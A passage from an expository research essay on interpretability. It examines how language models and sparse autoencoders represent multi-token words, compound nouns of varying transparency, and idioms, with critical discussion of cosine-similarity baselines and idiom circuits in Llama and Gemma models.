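With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it was supposed to copy exactly. With the same number ablated, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. Results were broadly similar for OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, although ablating token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia. Some heads seem to copy both words and tokens, so the division between word heads and token heads isn't complete.

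The information concept heads carry doesn't seem tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they patched those outputs into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

The same heads can be used to separate a word's meaning from its written form within a single vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, combined the weights of the concept heads into a matrix and applied it to Llama-2-7b's vectors. Sums such as "Athens − Greece + China" then gave the right answer (here "Beijing") about 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors. A matrix made from the token heads worked better for changes of form, such as "coding − code + dance" (which should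 give "dancing"). An SAE trained on the original vectors has to reconstruct both kinds of information, so a word may need latents for its form as well as its meaning.

### Choosing a layer for the dictionary

An SAE can find a unit only in layers where the model has already assembled it. At Layer 0 of Llama-2-7b, the vector at "astern" mostly represents that token alone, so an SAE trained there might have a latent for "astern" but probably not one for "northeastern". If naturally split words behave like artificially split ones, a four-token word should be mostly assembled by about Layer 5 or 6, and an SAE trained on a later layer could have a latent for it. In a model that learns a separate vector for each position, the analyst may have to use a later layer still. Choosing too late a layer can also be a problem. In the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, words became harder to recover in later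 layers, possibly because the vectors there increasingly represent the next token.

Existing dictionaries seem to follow this pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the English latents at layers 0 and 2 of a language model as mostly representing punctuation, function words, parts of words and short phrases. At layers 4 and 8, some latents represent longer phrases as units, including some idioms. These descriptions don't come from causal tests. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on medical records instead of ordinary text, 45.7% of latents at layer 0 responded to only one type of token, while the average latent at layer 6 responded to about 30 types.

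Even at the right layer, an SAE may have no latent for the word. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35–45% of the latents in a public SAE for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. Short sequences of common tokens occur so often in the training text that giving them latents reduces reconstruction error the most, which leaves fewer latents for rare words.

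Dooms and Wilhelm's solution adds a table with a standard vector for each token, so the latents only need to represent what the context adds. Fewer than 5% of the latents then responded strongly to any token on its own. But in "northeastern", the table would supply the standard vector for the token "astern", and the latents would have to correct it.

Another approach is to train the SAE on activations averaged over longer stretches of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations from Qwen3.5-9B over 32 to 512 tokens. High-level concepts made up 34.8% of the resulting latents, compared with 17.2% for an SAE trained on single positions at the same layer. Averaging probably helps more with topics than with words, since a single word has little effect on such a long average. The paper's test excluded any latent that a fixed phrase could explain, so a latent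 for exactly "northeastern" would have counted as a failure.

An analyst who finds a latent that is active at "astern" in "northeastern" still has to check whether it represents the whole word or only its last token. Testing it on "astern" alone would be a start, but words that the tokenizer can split in more than one way allow a stricter test. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens when it is capitalized and four when it isn't, and both versions end in the token "i". A latent for the place should be active at the end of both versions, but not at the end of other words whose last token is "i".

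## Compound nouns, whose parts predict some of the meaning

A bookstore is a store for books, and most people could work that out from the two words. A waterfall is water that falls, but rain is too, so the parts only narrow the meaning down. Someone who didn't know the word "dumbbell" would be unlikely to guess from its parts that it means a weight for exercising. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) explain in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* that the name comes from the object's resemblance to a church bell and from "dumb" in the sense of silent. Compositionality is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers can test whether models' vectors reflect these degrees.

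### How people rate compounds

Psychologists call a compound transparent if its meaning follows from its parts and opaque if it doesn't. *The English spaced compound word database* (Riedmann, Juhasz and colleagues, 2026) gives "flagpole" as a transparent example and "dumbbell" as an opaque one. Many compounds are only partly opaque. A crowbar is a bar but has no obvious connection with crows, and a jailbird has been in jail but isn't a bird.

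The largest set of ratings is in *LADEC* (Gagné, Spalding and Schmidtke, 2019), a database of more than 8,000 English compounds written without a space. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how predictable each compound's meaning is from its parts. They also rated how much of its own meaning each part keeps. "Crowbar" could score high for "bar" and low for "crow".

An earlier database contains people's ratings of how strongly each part is related to the compound, which isn't quite the same as how well the parts predict its meaning. "Dog" and "bone" are related, as Gagné and colleagues point out, but neither word is part of the other's meaning. They add that researchers don't agree on how to define or measure transparency. Predictability seems to be the measure closest to compositionality.

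### Predicting a compound's vector

Nagar and colleagues used the LADEC compounds to test four models that turn a text into a single vector. Three were commercial embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and the fourth was BERT, an older Google model. Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors for the two parts and $w$ the vector for the compound. A composition function predicts $w$ from $u$ and $v$, and they compared six:

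- addition, $u + v$;
- weighted addition, $\alpha u + \beta v$, with the same two weights for every compound;
- multiplication, which multiplies the two vectors number by number;
- dilation, which stretches one vector in the direction of the other;
- ridge regression, which learns two matrices and predicts $Au + Bv$ (plus a constant);
- a small neural network with two hidden layers.

The score was the cosine similarity between the prediction $\hat{w}$ and the real vector,

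$$\cos(\hat{w}, w) = \frac{\hat{w}^\top w}{\|\hat{w}\|\,\|w\|},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average scores were:

| Model | Compounds, addition | Compounds, ridge regression | Compounds, neural network | Adjective–noun phrases, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.865 | 0.921 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.854 | 0.893 |
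| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.703 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.838 |

Weighted addition and dilation scored almost exactly the same as plain addition. Multiplication failed, with scores near zero for the three commercial models and −0.61 for BERT. One reason may be that multiplication scrambles signs. If both parts' vectors have a negative number in the same position, the product there is positive.

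Ridge regression did best. It computes $Au$ from $u$ alone and $Bv$ from $v$ alone, so its predictions have no interaction term, and its success isn't evidence that the parts interact. Its advantage over addition means that a word's contribution to a compound differs from its standalone vector. For instance, "store" at the end of a compound nearly always means a shop or a stock of something, not the verb.

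Only the neural network could have learned complicated interactions, and it did no better than ridge regression. However, its last hidden layer had only 128 neurons, while the vectors it predicted contained between 768 and 3,072 numbers. That bottleneck might have limited its performance, so the comparison doesn't show that interactions are unimportant.

Nagar and colleagues also made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough", by recombining parts of existing ones. For Mistral's model, addition scored 0.862 on these and 0.854 on the real compounds. This shows that addition can work for a compound the model has never seen. Nagar and colleagues also conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training, but that doesn't follow, because the models had already learned from large amounts of text containing "zoo", "dough" and many other compounds.

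The last column of the table covers phrases that should be as compositional as possible. They combine 25 adjectives for colours, materials, sizes and shapes with 25 everyday nouns, including unlikely pairs such as "metal papaya". The three commercial models scored higher on these phrases than on the compounds, as expected if transparency matters. But the phrases also have a space between the words, which may help a model process the words separately.

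For the colour phrases, the researchers compared the sum of the word vectors with the vectors for paraphrases. In Google's and Mistral's models, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of "red" and "ball" than to the vector for "ball is red-colored", but it was closest to the vector for "red-colored ball".

### Are opaque compounds harder to predict?

If vectors followed human judgements, the sum would fit "bookstore" well and "dumbbell" badly. This tendency exists but is weak. The correlation between how well the parts predicted a compound's vector and how predictable people found its meaning was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's, 0.22 for Mistral's and −0.11 for BERT. The highest of these, 0.28, accounts for about 8% of the variation.

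Correlations were higher with ratings of how much of its own meaning the second part keeps, reaching 0.44 for Google's model. For the first part, none was above 0.17. This difference makes sense because the second part of an English compound usually names the kind of thing, as "store" does in "bookstore".

Nagar and colleagues' claim that the models behave consistently with human judgement seems too generous. An analyst couldn't use the fit of the sum to decide whether a particular compound is opaque. This may be because the vector for "dumbbell" partly reflects its spelling, and so resembles "dumb" and "bell" whatever the word means. The high scores for invented compounds are consistent with this explanation.

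### What cosine similarity can hide

A sum can be close to a compound's vector and still miss what is distinctive about the compound. Suppose that

$$\text{dumb} = (3,0,0), \quad \text{bell} = (0,4,0), \quad \text{dumbbell} = (3,4,2),$$

where the third coordinate represents exercise equipment. The sum of the parts is $(3,4,0)$, and its cosine similarity with "dumbbell" is

$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 4}{\sqrt{25}\,\sqrt{29}} \approx 0.93.$$

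An SAE with latents for only "dumb" and "bell" would reconstruct the dumbbell vector, $(3,4,2)$, as $(3,4,0)$, which would also suit a silent bell. Everything that makes the object a dumbbell is in the missing interaction term, $(0,0,2)$. Because that term has only 14% of the vector's squared length, the reconstruction error would be low, which could mislead an analyst into thinking the fit is excellent.

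A cosine similarity of $c$ leaves $1 - c^2$ of the squared length unexplained, even after the best rescaling. For a score of 0.85, that is about 28%. The score is the same whether the unexplained part contains the distinctive meaning or something irrelevant, such as the missing space between the words.

High scores can also arise when the parts have nothing to do with the compound. If all of a model's vectors share a large component, any two of them will be similar. Suppose the shared component is the fourth coordinate below:

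$$\text{dumb} = (1,0,0,3), \quad \text{bell} = (0,1,0,3), \quad \text{dumbbell} = (0,0,1,3).$$

Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.90. The sum of the vectors for "dumb" and "bell" has a similarity of 0.92 with the vector for "dumbbell", even though the compound's vector shares only the common component with theirs. Removing that component reduces the similarity to zero.

Something like this seems to happen in BERT. Addition scored higher for BERT than for any other model, but random pairs of BERT's compound vectors were also very similar. Nagar and colleagues compared the two sets of scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.29 for BERT and about 0.82 for the other three models, so their judgment that BERT is the least compositional is reasonable.

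Their baseline is still too easy to beat. In the example above, the sum scores slightly higher than a random pair (0.92 against 0.90) only because adding two vectors dilutes what is specific to each. A fairer test would compare the sum of the right parts with the sum of the wrong ones, such as "book" plus "fall" for "dumbbell".

The same problem affects other comparisons. In *The 'aftermath' of compounds*, Joshi (2025) estimated the transparency of 628 compounds from their cosine similarity to their parts. He used BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. BERT's average estimates were closer to the human ratings, and Joshi concludes that BERT reflects human judgement better. But GloVe's estimates correlated at 0.31 with how predictable people found the compounds, and BERT's at only 0.10. BERT's estimates may be in the right range simply because all its similarities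 are high.

In an appendix, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares the vector for a two-word text with the sum of its words' vectors. The average similarity is almost exactly 1 for Word2Vec, another method with fixed word vectors, and 0.79 for BERT. Word2Vec's score probably follows from how the vectors for the two-word texts were computed, since people usually get a Word2Vec vector for an arbitrary pair of words by adding or averaging the words' vectors.

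### Stricter tests

A stricter test is whether the prediction is closer to the right compound than to any other. Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, ran this test on about 42,000 Mandarin compounds using fixed word vectors. They compared two prediction methods. CAOSS learns one pair of matrices for the whole language, much like ridge regression. Their own method learns what each word typically adds to its compounds.

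For example, the Mandarin word for "flood water" combines "huge" and "water". Subtracting the vector for "huge" from the vector for the compound gives the shift that "water" produces there. Let $\bar{d}_1$ be the average shift for the first part over all the known compounds that begin with it, and $\bar{d}_2$ the average shift for the second part over those that end with it. The prediction is

$$\hat{w} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(u + \bar{d}_1) + (v + \bar{d}_2)\bigr].$$

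On compounds held out from training, this method found the right compound 17% of the time and CAOSS 16%. When the held-out compounds were the rarest tenth, this method fell to 12% and CAOSS to 9%. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) reports a similar 18% for plain addition on held-out compounds.

These results are far better than chance, and a wrong answer may still be a near-synonym, but they look much less impressive than a cosine similarity of 0.9. Both Mandarin methods also add separate contributions from the two parts, so neither can represent an interaction between them. Shen and Baayen's method lets "water" have a special meaning in compounds, but that meaning must be the same in every compound where "water" has the same position.

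Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied longer texts in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, using sentences labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre". They learned a vector for each concept and added these vectors to predict the average vector of sentences with a held-out combination of concepts. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels.

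Llama-2-7b had the highest cosine similarity, 0.94, but shuffled labels already gave 0.82. SBERT, a model designed for comparing sentences, scored 0.78, a larger improvement over its shuffled-label score of 0.49. SBERT also placed the right combination among the five closest 59% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama, so cosine similarity alone would rank the two models in the wrong order.

The baseline also affects the interpretation of the results across layers. In SBERT, the cosine similarity dropped from 0.94 to 0.78 at the last layer, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a decline in compositionality. But the score with shuffled labels dropped more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the real labels grew from 0.11 to 0.29. Identification got slightly worse, so the evidence for a decline is mixed.

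An untrained BERT scored 0.988 with both real and shuffled labels. The right combination was still among its five closest matches 44% of the time, as often as for the same model after a million training steps. This is probably because sentences about the same concepts share words, and even a network with random weights passes on some information about which words it received. So success at identification doesn't show that a model has learned to combine meanings either.

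All of these experiments use one vector for a whole word or text. For Llama and SBERT, that vector is an average over tokens, so it is automatically additive to some extent. Additivity could be considerably weaker at a single position, such as the last token of "dumbbell".

### Compounds over time

A popular hypothesis in linguistics is that compounds start out transparent and become less so as they acquire new uses. *Losing My Composure* (Jenkins, Raimundo Schulz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 English and 23 German compounds. Participants read passages from different decades, going back to the 1810s in English and the 1680s in German, and rated from 0 to 5 how much the compound's meaning related to each part.

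There was almost no overall trend. The average change was −0.016 for English and −0.001 for German, much smaller than the usual variation from one decade to the next. Ratings for individual compounds did change, though. The German "Donnerwetter" ("thunder" plus "weather") originally meant a thunderstorm and later also became an exclamation, roughly "damn!". Its ratings fell in the eighteenth century but were still well above the middle of the scale in 1800.

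The sample limits what one can conclude. Jenkins and colleagues needed compounds that were common over several decades, and chose mostly transparent ones such as "coffee pot" and "church bell". Raters also agreed only modestly, even after the researchers excluded anyone whose agreement with the other raters was no better than chance.

A compound can also become more or less transparent while its meaning stays the same. In an earlier study, people rated the contribution of "web" to "web site" at 2.7 out of 5, which is fairly high for a word that began there as a metaphor from spiders' webs. Jenkins and colleagues discuss the suggestion that "web" now means the World Wide Web, which would mean "web site" has become more compositional. "Trust fund" divided raters for a similar reason. "Trust" contributes little to the compound if it means confidence in someone, but a lot if it means a legal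 arrangement for managing money.

How compositional a compound is depends on how it is used and on what its parts mean to the reader at the time. LADEC gives each compound a single rating without any context, which may be one reason the correlations with its ratings are so low. A language model learns from texts of many periods and may represent "Donnerwetter" differently in a weather report and in a curse. An analyst should therefore rate compounds in the test sentences and avoid averaging a word's vectors over different senses.

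It is unclear whether vectors can track such changes. Jenkins and colleagues trained models on historical texts and fitted a straight line between each compound's predicted and human ratings over periods of up to five decades. The best models had an average $R^2$ of 0.36 for English and 0.33 for German. With only five points, unrelated series of random numbers would average about 0.25.

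## Idioms

The parts of a compound often give some clue to its meaning, but a model has to retrieve the meaning of "kick the bucket" from memory when it processes the last word. Researchers now have a fairly good idea of where in a model this happens, but know much less about how. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether SAE latents represent the meanings of idioms.

### Earlier work on translation and recall

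Translation is useful for studying idioms because the output shows whether the model treated an expression as figurative or literal. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) studied models that translate English into seven European languages. It used about 37,000 sentences containing expressions like "at sea", which can be figurative or literal, and checked whether the translation contained a literal counterpart of a key word in the expression. By this measure, the models translated figurative expressions word for word in 76–82% of cases, depending on the language. Some of these translations may be right, since two languages can share an idiom, but most are probably mistakes.

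Dankers and colleagues then compared how the models processed figurative expressions that they paraphrased and literal ones that they translated word for word. In the part of the models that processes the English sentence, the words of the figurative expressions attended more to one another and less to the surrounding sentence. The researchers conclude that the models group an idiom's words into something like a single unit, and that mistranslations occur when this grouping is too weak.

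In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied memory using 814 English idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the idiom. Only someone who knows the idiom would complete "crying over spilt" with "milk" rather than "wine" or "juice". GPT-2 medium completed 45% of the 814 idioms correctly, and GPT-2 large completed 48%.

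To see how the answer develops, they applied the model's final output step to the vector $h^\ell$ at every layer $\ell$,

$$p^\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(E h^\ell),$$

where $E$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For memorized idioms, the last word first climbed to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed low. In GPT-2 large, it was still below 0.1 at layer 20. The probability then rose steeply in the upper layers, to more than 0.6 on average, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary text. Switching off MLP neurons in early layers damaged recall, but switching them off in upper layers didn't.

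Completing an idiom is different from understanding it. A model predicts "milk" from its state at "spilt", before the idiom is complete, and could memorize the words without learning that they are about regret. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested understanding separately and found that models understood idioms they had memorized notably better than ones they hadn't, though some models also did well on unmemorized Chinese idioms. The advantage for memorized idioms may not come from memorizing the wording, because common idioms also appear in more contexts that reveal their meaning.

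### Figurative and literal scores

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested meaning more directly, using 245 idioms whose literal reading people find plausible. It put each idiom into an unfinished sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuing with "old" or "sick" indicates a figurative reading, while "angry" or "mad" suggests a literal kick.

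To find suitable continuations for every idiom, they had a larger model write a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They compared the larger model's predictions after the two paraphrases. The 20 tokens that the figurative paraphrase favoured most form the set $C_f$, and the 20 that the literal one favoured most form $C_l$. The scores for a sentence $s$ are the total probabilities of the two sets,

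$$F(s) = \sum_{c \in C_f} p(c \mid s), \qquad L(s) = \sum_{c \in C_l} p(c \mid s).$$

Most of the experiments used the small model Llama-3.2-1B, and the main results were similar in three other models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

Oh and colleagues took one attention or MLP component at a time and replaced its output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. Only replacements in the early layers had much effect. Replacing the attention output at layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16, and replacing MLP outputs in layers 0 to 2 had a similar effect. Because the average comes from idiom sentences, it should largely preserve anything the idioms have in common. The drop in the figurative score therefore seems to come from losing information about the particular idiom, rather than a general signal that some idiom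 is present.

The same replacement at layer 1 had a much smaller effect on the paraphrases. For "die", this might be because a single word doesn't need attention to combine its parts. But "kick the container" has as many words as the idiom, so the smaller effect there is better evidence that the early layers do something special for idioms.

Replacing components after layer 4 had almost no effect. But removing what a late layer adds leaves everything that earlier layers have added in the residual stream, where later tokens can still read it. The result therefore doesn't establish Oh and colleagues' suggestion that later tokens no longer use the vectors at the idiom after layer 4.

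### Moving the idiom into a literal sentence

Oh and colleagues also identified 20 attention heads whose removal lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. They patched the outputs of these heads and of the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. On average, the figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29. Patching random components changed each score by less than 0.01.

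The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average, but the patch must have made the figurative reading less likely for some sentences. The standard deviation of the change was 0.49. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.38 if the patch had never lowered the figurative score.

The comparison with random components is also weaker than it looks. Of the 20 idiom heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, but only four of the 20 random heads are. The earlier experiment showed that components at the idiom's tokens have little effect after layer 4, so most of the random heads would probably have done nothing even if idiom heads weren't special. Random heads from the same layers as the idiom heads would be a fairer comparison.

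The experiment also doesn't establish what information the patch carries over. The early MLP outputs at "bucket" contain information about the word itself, so patching them into "kick the container" may partly restore that word. Later components could then recognize the idiom in the usual way. The patched outputs are often enough to trigger the figurative reading, but they needn't contain the meaning "die".

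### Two routes to the output

The model keeps the literal reading after it retrieves the figurative one. Oh et al. traced how each reading reaches the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

One route goes through "because", the first token after the idiom. From about layer 4, the vector at that token resembled an embedding of the figurative paraphrase more than an embedding of the literal one. Replacing this vector with the one from the figurative paraphrase raised the figurative score by up to 0.17. Replacing it with the one from the literal paraphrase lowered the figurative score by up to 0.10 and raised the literal score by up to 0.13.

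The other route bypasses "because". To isolate it, they replaced the vectors at the idiom with those from a paraphrase, but restored the original vector at "because". With the figurative paraphrase, the literal score fell by up to 0.25 and the figurative score rose by up to 0.20. With the literal paraphrase, neither score changed by more than 0.10. This is what one would expect if this route carries mainly the literal reading.

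The separation is incomplete, since every replacement changed both scores. Oh and colleagues call the second route direct, but restoring "because" doesn't stop information from passing through "he" and "was", which also come before the prediction. Even so, an analyst who examined only the vector at "because" would probably underestimate how much of the literal reading survives.

Context can change the balance between the readings. In one set of tests, a sentence before the idiom suggested either death ("His breath rattled after every step") or a literal kick ("The vending machine ate his coins"). After a literal context, replacing the MLP output at layer 1 still lowered the figurative score by up to 0.33, so the model seems to retrieve the figurative meaning even when the context supports the literal one. In the same contexts, replacing the attention outputs in layers 3 to 7 raised the figurative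 score and lowered the literal one, the reverse of the earlier result. These layers apparently use the context to correct the first reading. However, the tests included only sentences where context had shifted the model's predictions in the right direction, so they don't show what happens when a model misreads an idiom.

### Eight idioms in Gemma-2-2B

Oh et al. mostly measured whole layers and heads. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced which token each head reads from, using eight idioms in Gemma-2-2B.

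Each idiom had several corrupted versions. For "That was a piece of cake", these included "That was a slice of cake" and "That was a piece of pie", which keep the grammar and most of the literal meaning but lose the idiom. A separate sentence, "That was easy", stated the idiom's meaning.

Gomes then compared the vector at the last token of each sentence with the vector at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the paraphrase, while the corrupted versions stayed below about 0.45. So something in the first few layers moves "a piece of cake" toward "easy" much more than it moves "a slice of cake".

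To find out what, Gomes ran the model on the idiom and replaced its internal connections one at a time with their values from a corrupted run. For each connection, the drop in similarity was

$$d = \cos(h_{\text{easy}}, h_{\text{before}}) - \cos(h_{\text{easy}}, h_{\text{after}}),$$

where $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the idiom's vectors before and after the replacement. Connections with a large enough $d$ in either direction stayed in the circuit, and the rest kept their corrupted values. Gomes repeated this with different corruptions and combined the results, because one replacement word may be too similar to the original to expose every connection.

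Nearly all the important exchange of information between tokens took place in layers 0 to 2, mostly at the idiom's last token. But the idiom became clearly more similar to its paraphrase only from about layer 3. Gomes concludes that attention first brings the words together and that layers 3 to 5 then integrate them into a figurative meaning. The first half of this conclusion is based on interventions, but the second relies on the similarity curves, since Gomes didn't intervene on the processing within single tokens.

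Some heads, which Gomes calls idiom heads, appear in several circuits. The clearest case is head 0 in layer 2. Replacing it lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of the eight idioms. The exceptions were "a piece of cake", which depended mainly on a head in layer 1, and "rocket science", for which replacing a head never lowered the similarity by more than 0.03. These are the only two of the eight without a verb or preposition among their key words, so the head may respond to certain grammatical patterns, although eight idioms are too few to tell.

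Early processing can also change where later heads attend. When Gomes replaced "the" in "kicked the bucket" with "a" or "this", later heads at "bucket" attended differently to "kicked". Information about "the" had already reached "bucket", and those heads used it to choose where to attend. A function word can therefore affect whether the model puts the idiom together.

### Matching the words of an idiom

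If the same head is used for many idioms, it might detect a property that idiom words share. Gomes tested this by examining what determines which earlier tokens head 0 in layer 2 attends to.

An attention head computes a query vector $q$ at the current position and a key vector $k$ at each position it can attend to. The larger the dot product $q^\top k$, the more attention it pays to that position. Gomes put four idioms of the same form into "He ___ the ___" and computed the products for every combination of noun and verb:

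| Query from | Key from "kicked" | Key from "hit" | Key from "missed" | Key from "faced" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bucket" | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| "sack" | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| "boat" | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| "music" | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

The products for the real idioms are on the diagonal and average 76. The other twelve average about 20.

Suppose there were a general idiom direction $g$, of length 1, and that every query and key had a component of size $c$ along it. If $s_i$ and $t_j$ are what remains of noun $i$'s query and verb $j$'s key, then

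$$q_i^\top k_j = c^2 + s_i^\top t_j.$$

The shared direction would add $c^2$ to all sixteen products. If $c^2$ were large, "music" would match "missed" fairly well, since both words belong to idioms, but their product is 0. So a shared direction can't explain much of the matching unless the other components happen to cancel its contribution. Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction in this space, and that the noun's query and the verb's key align along it.

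The matching isn't very precise, though. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average product with "kicked" was still 66, almost as high as for the idiom itself. In contrast, replacing "music" with "musical" or "songs" reduced the product with "faced" from 81 to −3. This head would therefore attend strongly to "kicked" even in "He kicked the pail", so other components have to distinguish the idiom from the literal phrase.

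This evidence covers only how one head selects tokens in four idioms. Some component elsewhere in the model could still add a general direction for "this phrase is figurative" after the words have been matched.

### Signs of a general direction

There is some evidence that the residual stream has a direction for idioms. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's release of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, presents one latent as "The Idiom Feature". Its examples include "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head". They are only illustrative and aren't compared with similar phrases that aren't idioms, but they suggest that one latent can respond to idioms with unrelated meanings.

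Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, trained linear probes to distinguish 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 ordinary ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at 97.5%, from layer 12 onwards. In Gemma-3-1B, it peaked at 85%, at the input layer, where the model hasn't yet combined any words. The probes at that layer must have relied on individual words, for example because "bullet" occurred only in an idiom. Llama's result could partly have the same cause, because the two groups of sentences contained different words.

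In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) report a stronger result for metaphor. They looked for directions that distinguish sentences like "The welcome was warm" from "The coffee was warm" in seven models. In the main tests, they learned a subspace of 16 or 32 dimensions and replaced only the part of the activation inside it. This switched the model's answer between "literal" and "metaphoric" for 64–84% of test sentences, depending on the model. Moving activations in the same way could also change how a model explained a word. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's explanation of "icy pavement" changed from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly".

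Li and colleagues removed idioms from their noun data, so the subspace may not cover them. Readers can also often work out metaphors like "warm welcome", unlike idioms such as "kick the bucket". But the experiment makes it plausible that models represent figurativeness in general, as well as the meanings of particular phrases. A direction for figurativeness would help an analyst notice an idiom but wouldn't reveal what it means.

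### What circuit analysis has explained

Studies by Gomes and by Oh and colleagues used different models and measures of an idiom's meaning, but both found that attention in the first few layers combines the idiom's words. This resembles detokenization, in which early layers assemble split words. The agreement is good evidence that analysts can trace a circuit for an idiom even though its meaning is not compositional.

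The circuits don't explain the most distinctive step in understanding an idiom, which is how the model gets from "kicked" and "bucket" to "died". Gomes deliberately leaves out processing within a single token, including the MLPs, while calling it crucial for turning the literal meaning into the figurative one. Oh and colleagues showed that early MLPs matter, but they didn't identify which neurons store the association or what activates them. An attention head that attends from "bucket" to "kicked" could do the same when the kick is literal.

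Both methods also require the analyst to know the meaning in advance. Gomes needs "He died" to measure similarity, and Oh and colleagues need paraphrases to choose the two sets of words. This is no problem for a familiar idiom, but an analyst who didn't know what an unfamiliar phrase meant to the model could find out with these methods only by trying many possible paraphrases.

A vector can also become more similar to a paraphrase without the model adding the paraphrase's meaning. Suppose a space has one coordinate for "bucket" and one for "died", and the paraphrase is $(0,1)$. Reducing the "bucket" coordinate of $(2,1)$ to give $(1,1)$ raises the cosine similarity with the paraphrase from 0.45 to 0.71, though the "died" coordinate hasn't changed. A head could therefore appear in one of Gomes's circuits because it suppresses the literal meaning. The corrupted versions help, since the model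 should suppress the literal meaning less in "kicked the pail", but they can't distinguish suppressing the literal meaning from adding the idiomatic one.

Gomes mentions comparing the sentences' SAE latents instead of their whole vectors as a possible improvement, but didn't try it. In this example, an analyst could then see whether the latent for "bucket" had weakened or the one for "died" had strengthened.

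### Latents labelled as idioms

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether an SAE represents an idiom's meaning. The nearest work concerns single words with several meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests of whether SAE latents separate these meanings, and points out that reconstruction error and sparsity don't measure this. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks down a model's score for a word into contributions from sparse features. For each meaning of the word, it uses training sentences to select eight features, then uses those features to identify the meaning in new sentences. In all three models tested, this worked better than the same procedure with shuffled labels.

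There are many possible idiom latents to test. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse SAE latents, lists examples with automatically generated labels. Three latents connected with "tip of the iceberg" illustrate why the labels aren't enough:

- A latent for attention outputs in GPT-2 has a label that names this idiom and is active on only about 0.001% of tokens. The word it promotes most is "iceberg", so it may help the model complete the phrase, before the meaning of the whole could be present.
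- Another latent's label describes something that is just a small part of a larger issue, which is close to what the idiom means. But this latent also promotes "iceberg" more than any other word.
- A latent in Gemma-2-27B is active on every "iceberg", including "iceberg lettuce", so it seems to represent the word.

The same dictionary for Gemma-2-27B also has at least two general idiom latents. One responds to phrases such as "bite the bullet" and "same page", and the other to content words in common idioms, such as "bandwagon". A more recent dictionary, for Gemma-3-12B, has a latent for idiomatic phrases that promotes the word "proverbial", which would fit near many idioms regardless of their meaning. If these labels are right, the latents mark phrases as idioms without distinguishing "kick the bucket" from "bite the bullet".

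Two latents for Gemma-2-2B, the model Gomes studied, are more useful candidates. Both are in a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 5, just after the layers where "kicked the bucket" becomes similar to "died". One is labelled "phrases related to death and passing away". It promotes "died", "deceased" and their equivalents in other languages, which suggests that it represents the meaning rather than an English word. The other is labelled "informal expressions and idiomatic phrases", but this label is less convincing because many of the tokens the latent promotes are fragments of computer code. Neuronpedia's pages don't report whether either latent is active at the end of "He kicked the bucket".

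### An experiment that would test SAE latents

Checking that one sentence would take a few minutes, but a useful test needs several idioms and controls. That test wouldn't require training new SAEs, since Gemma Scope includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B.

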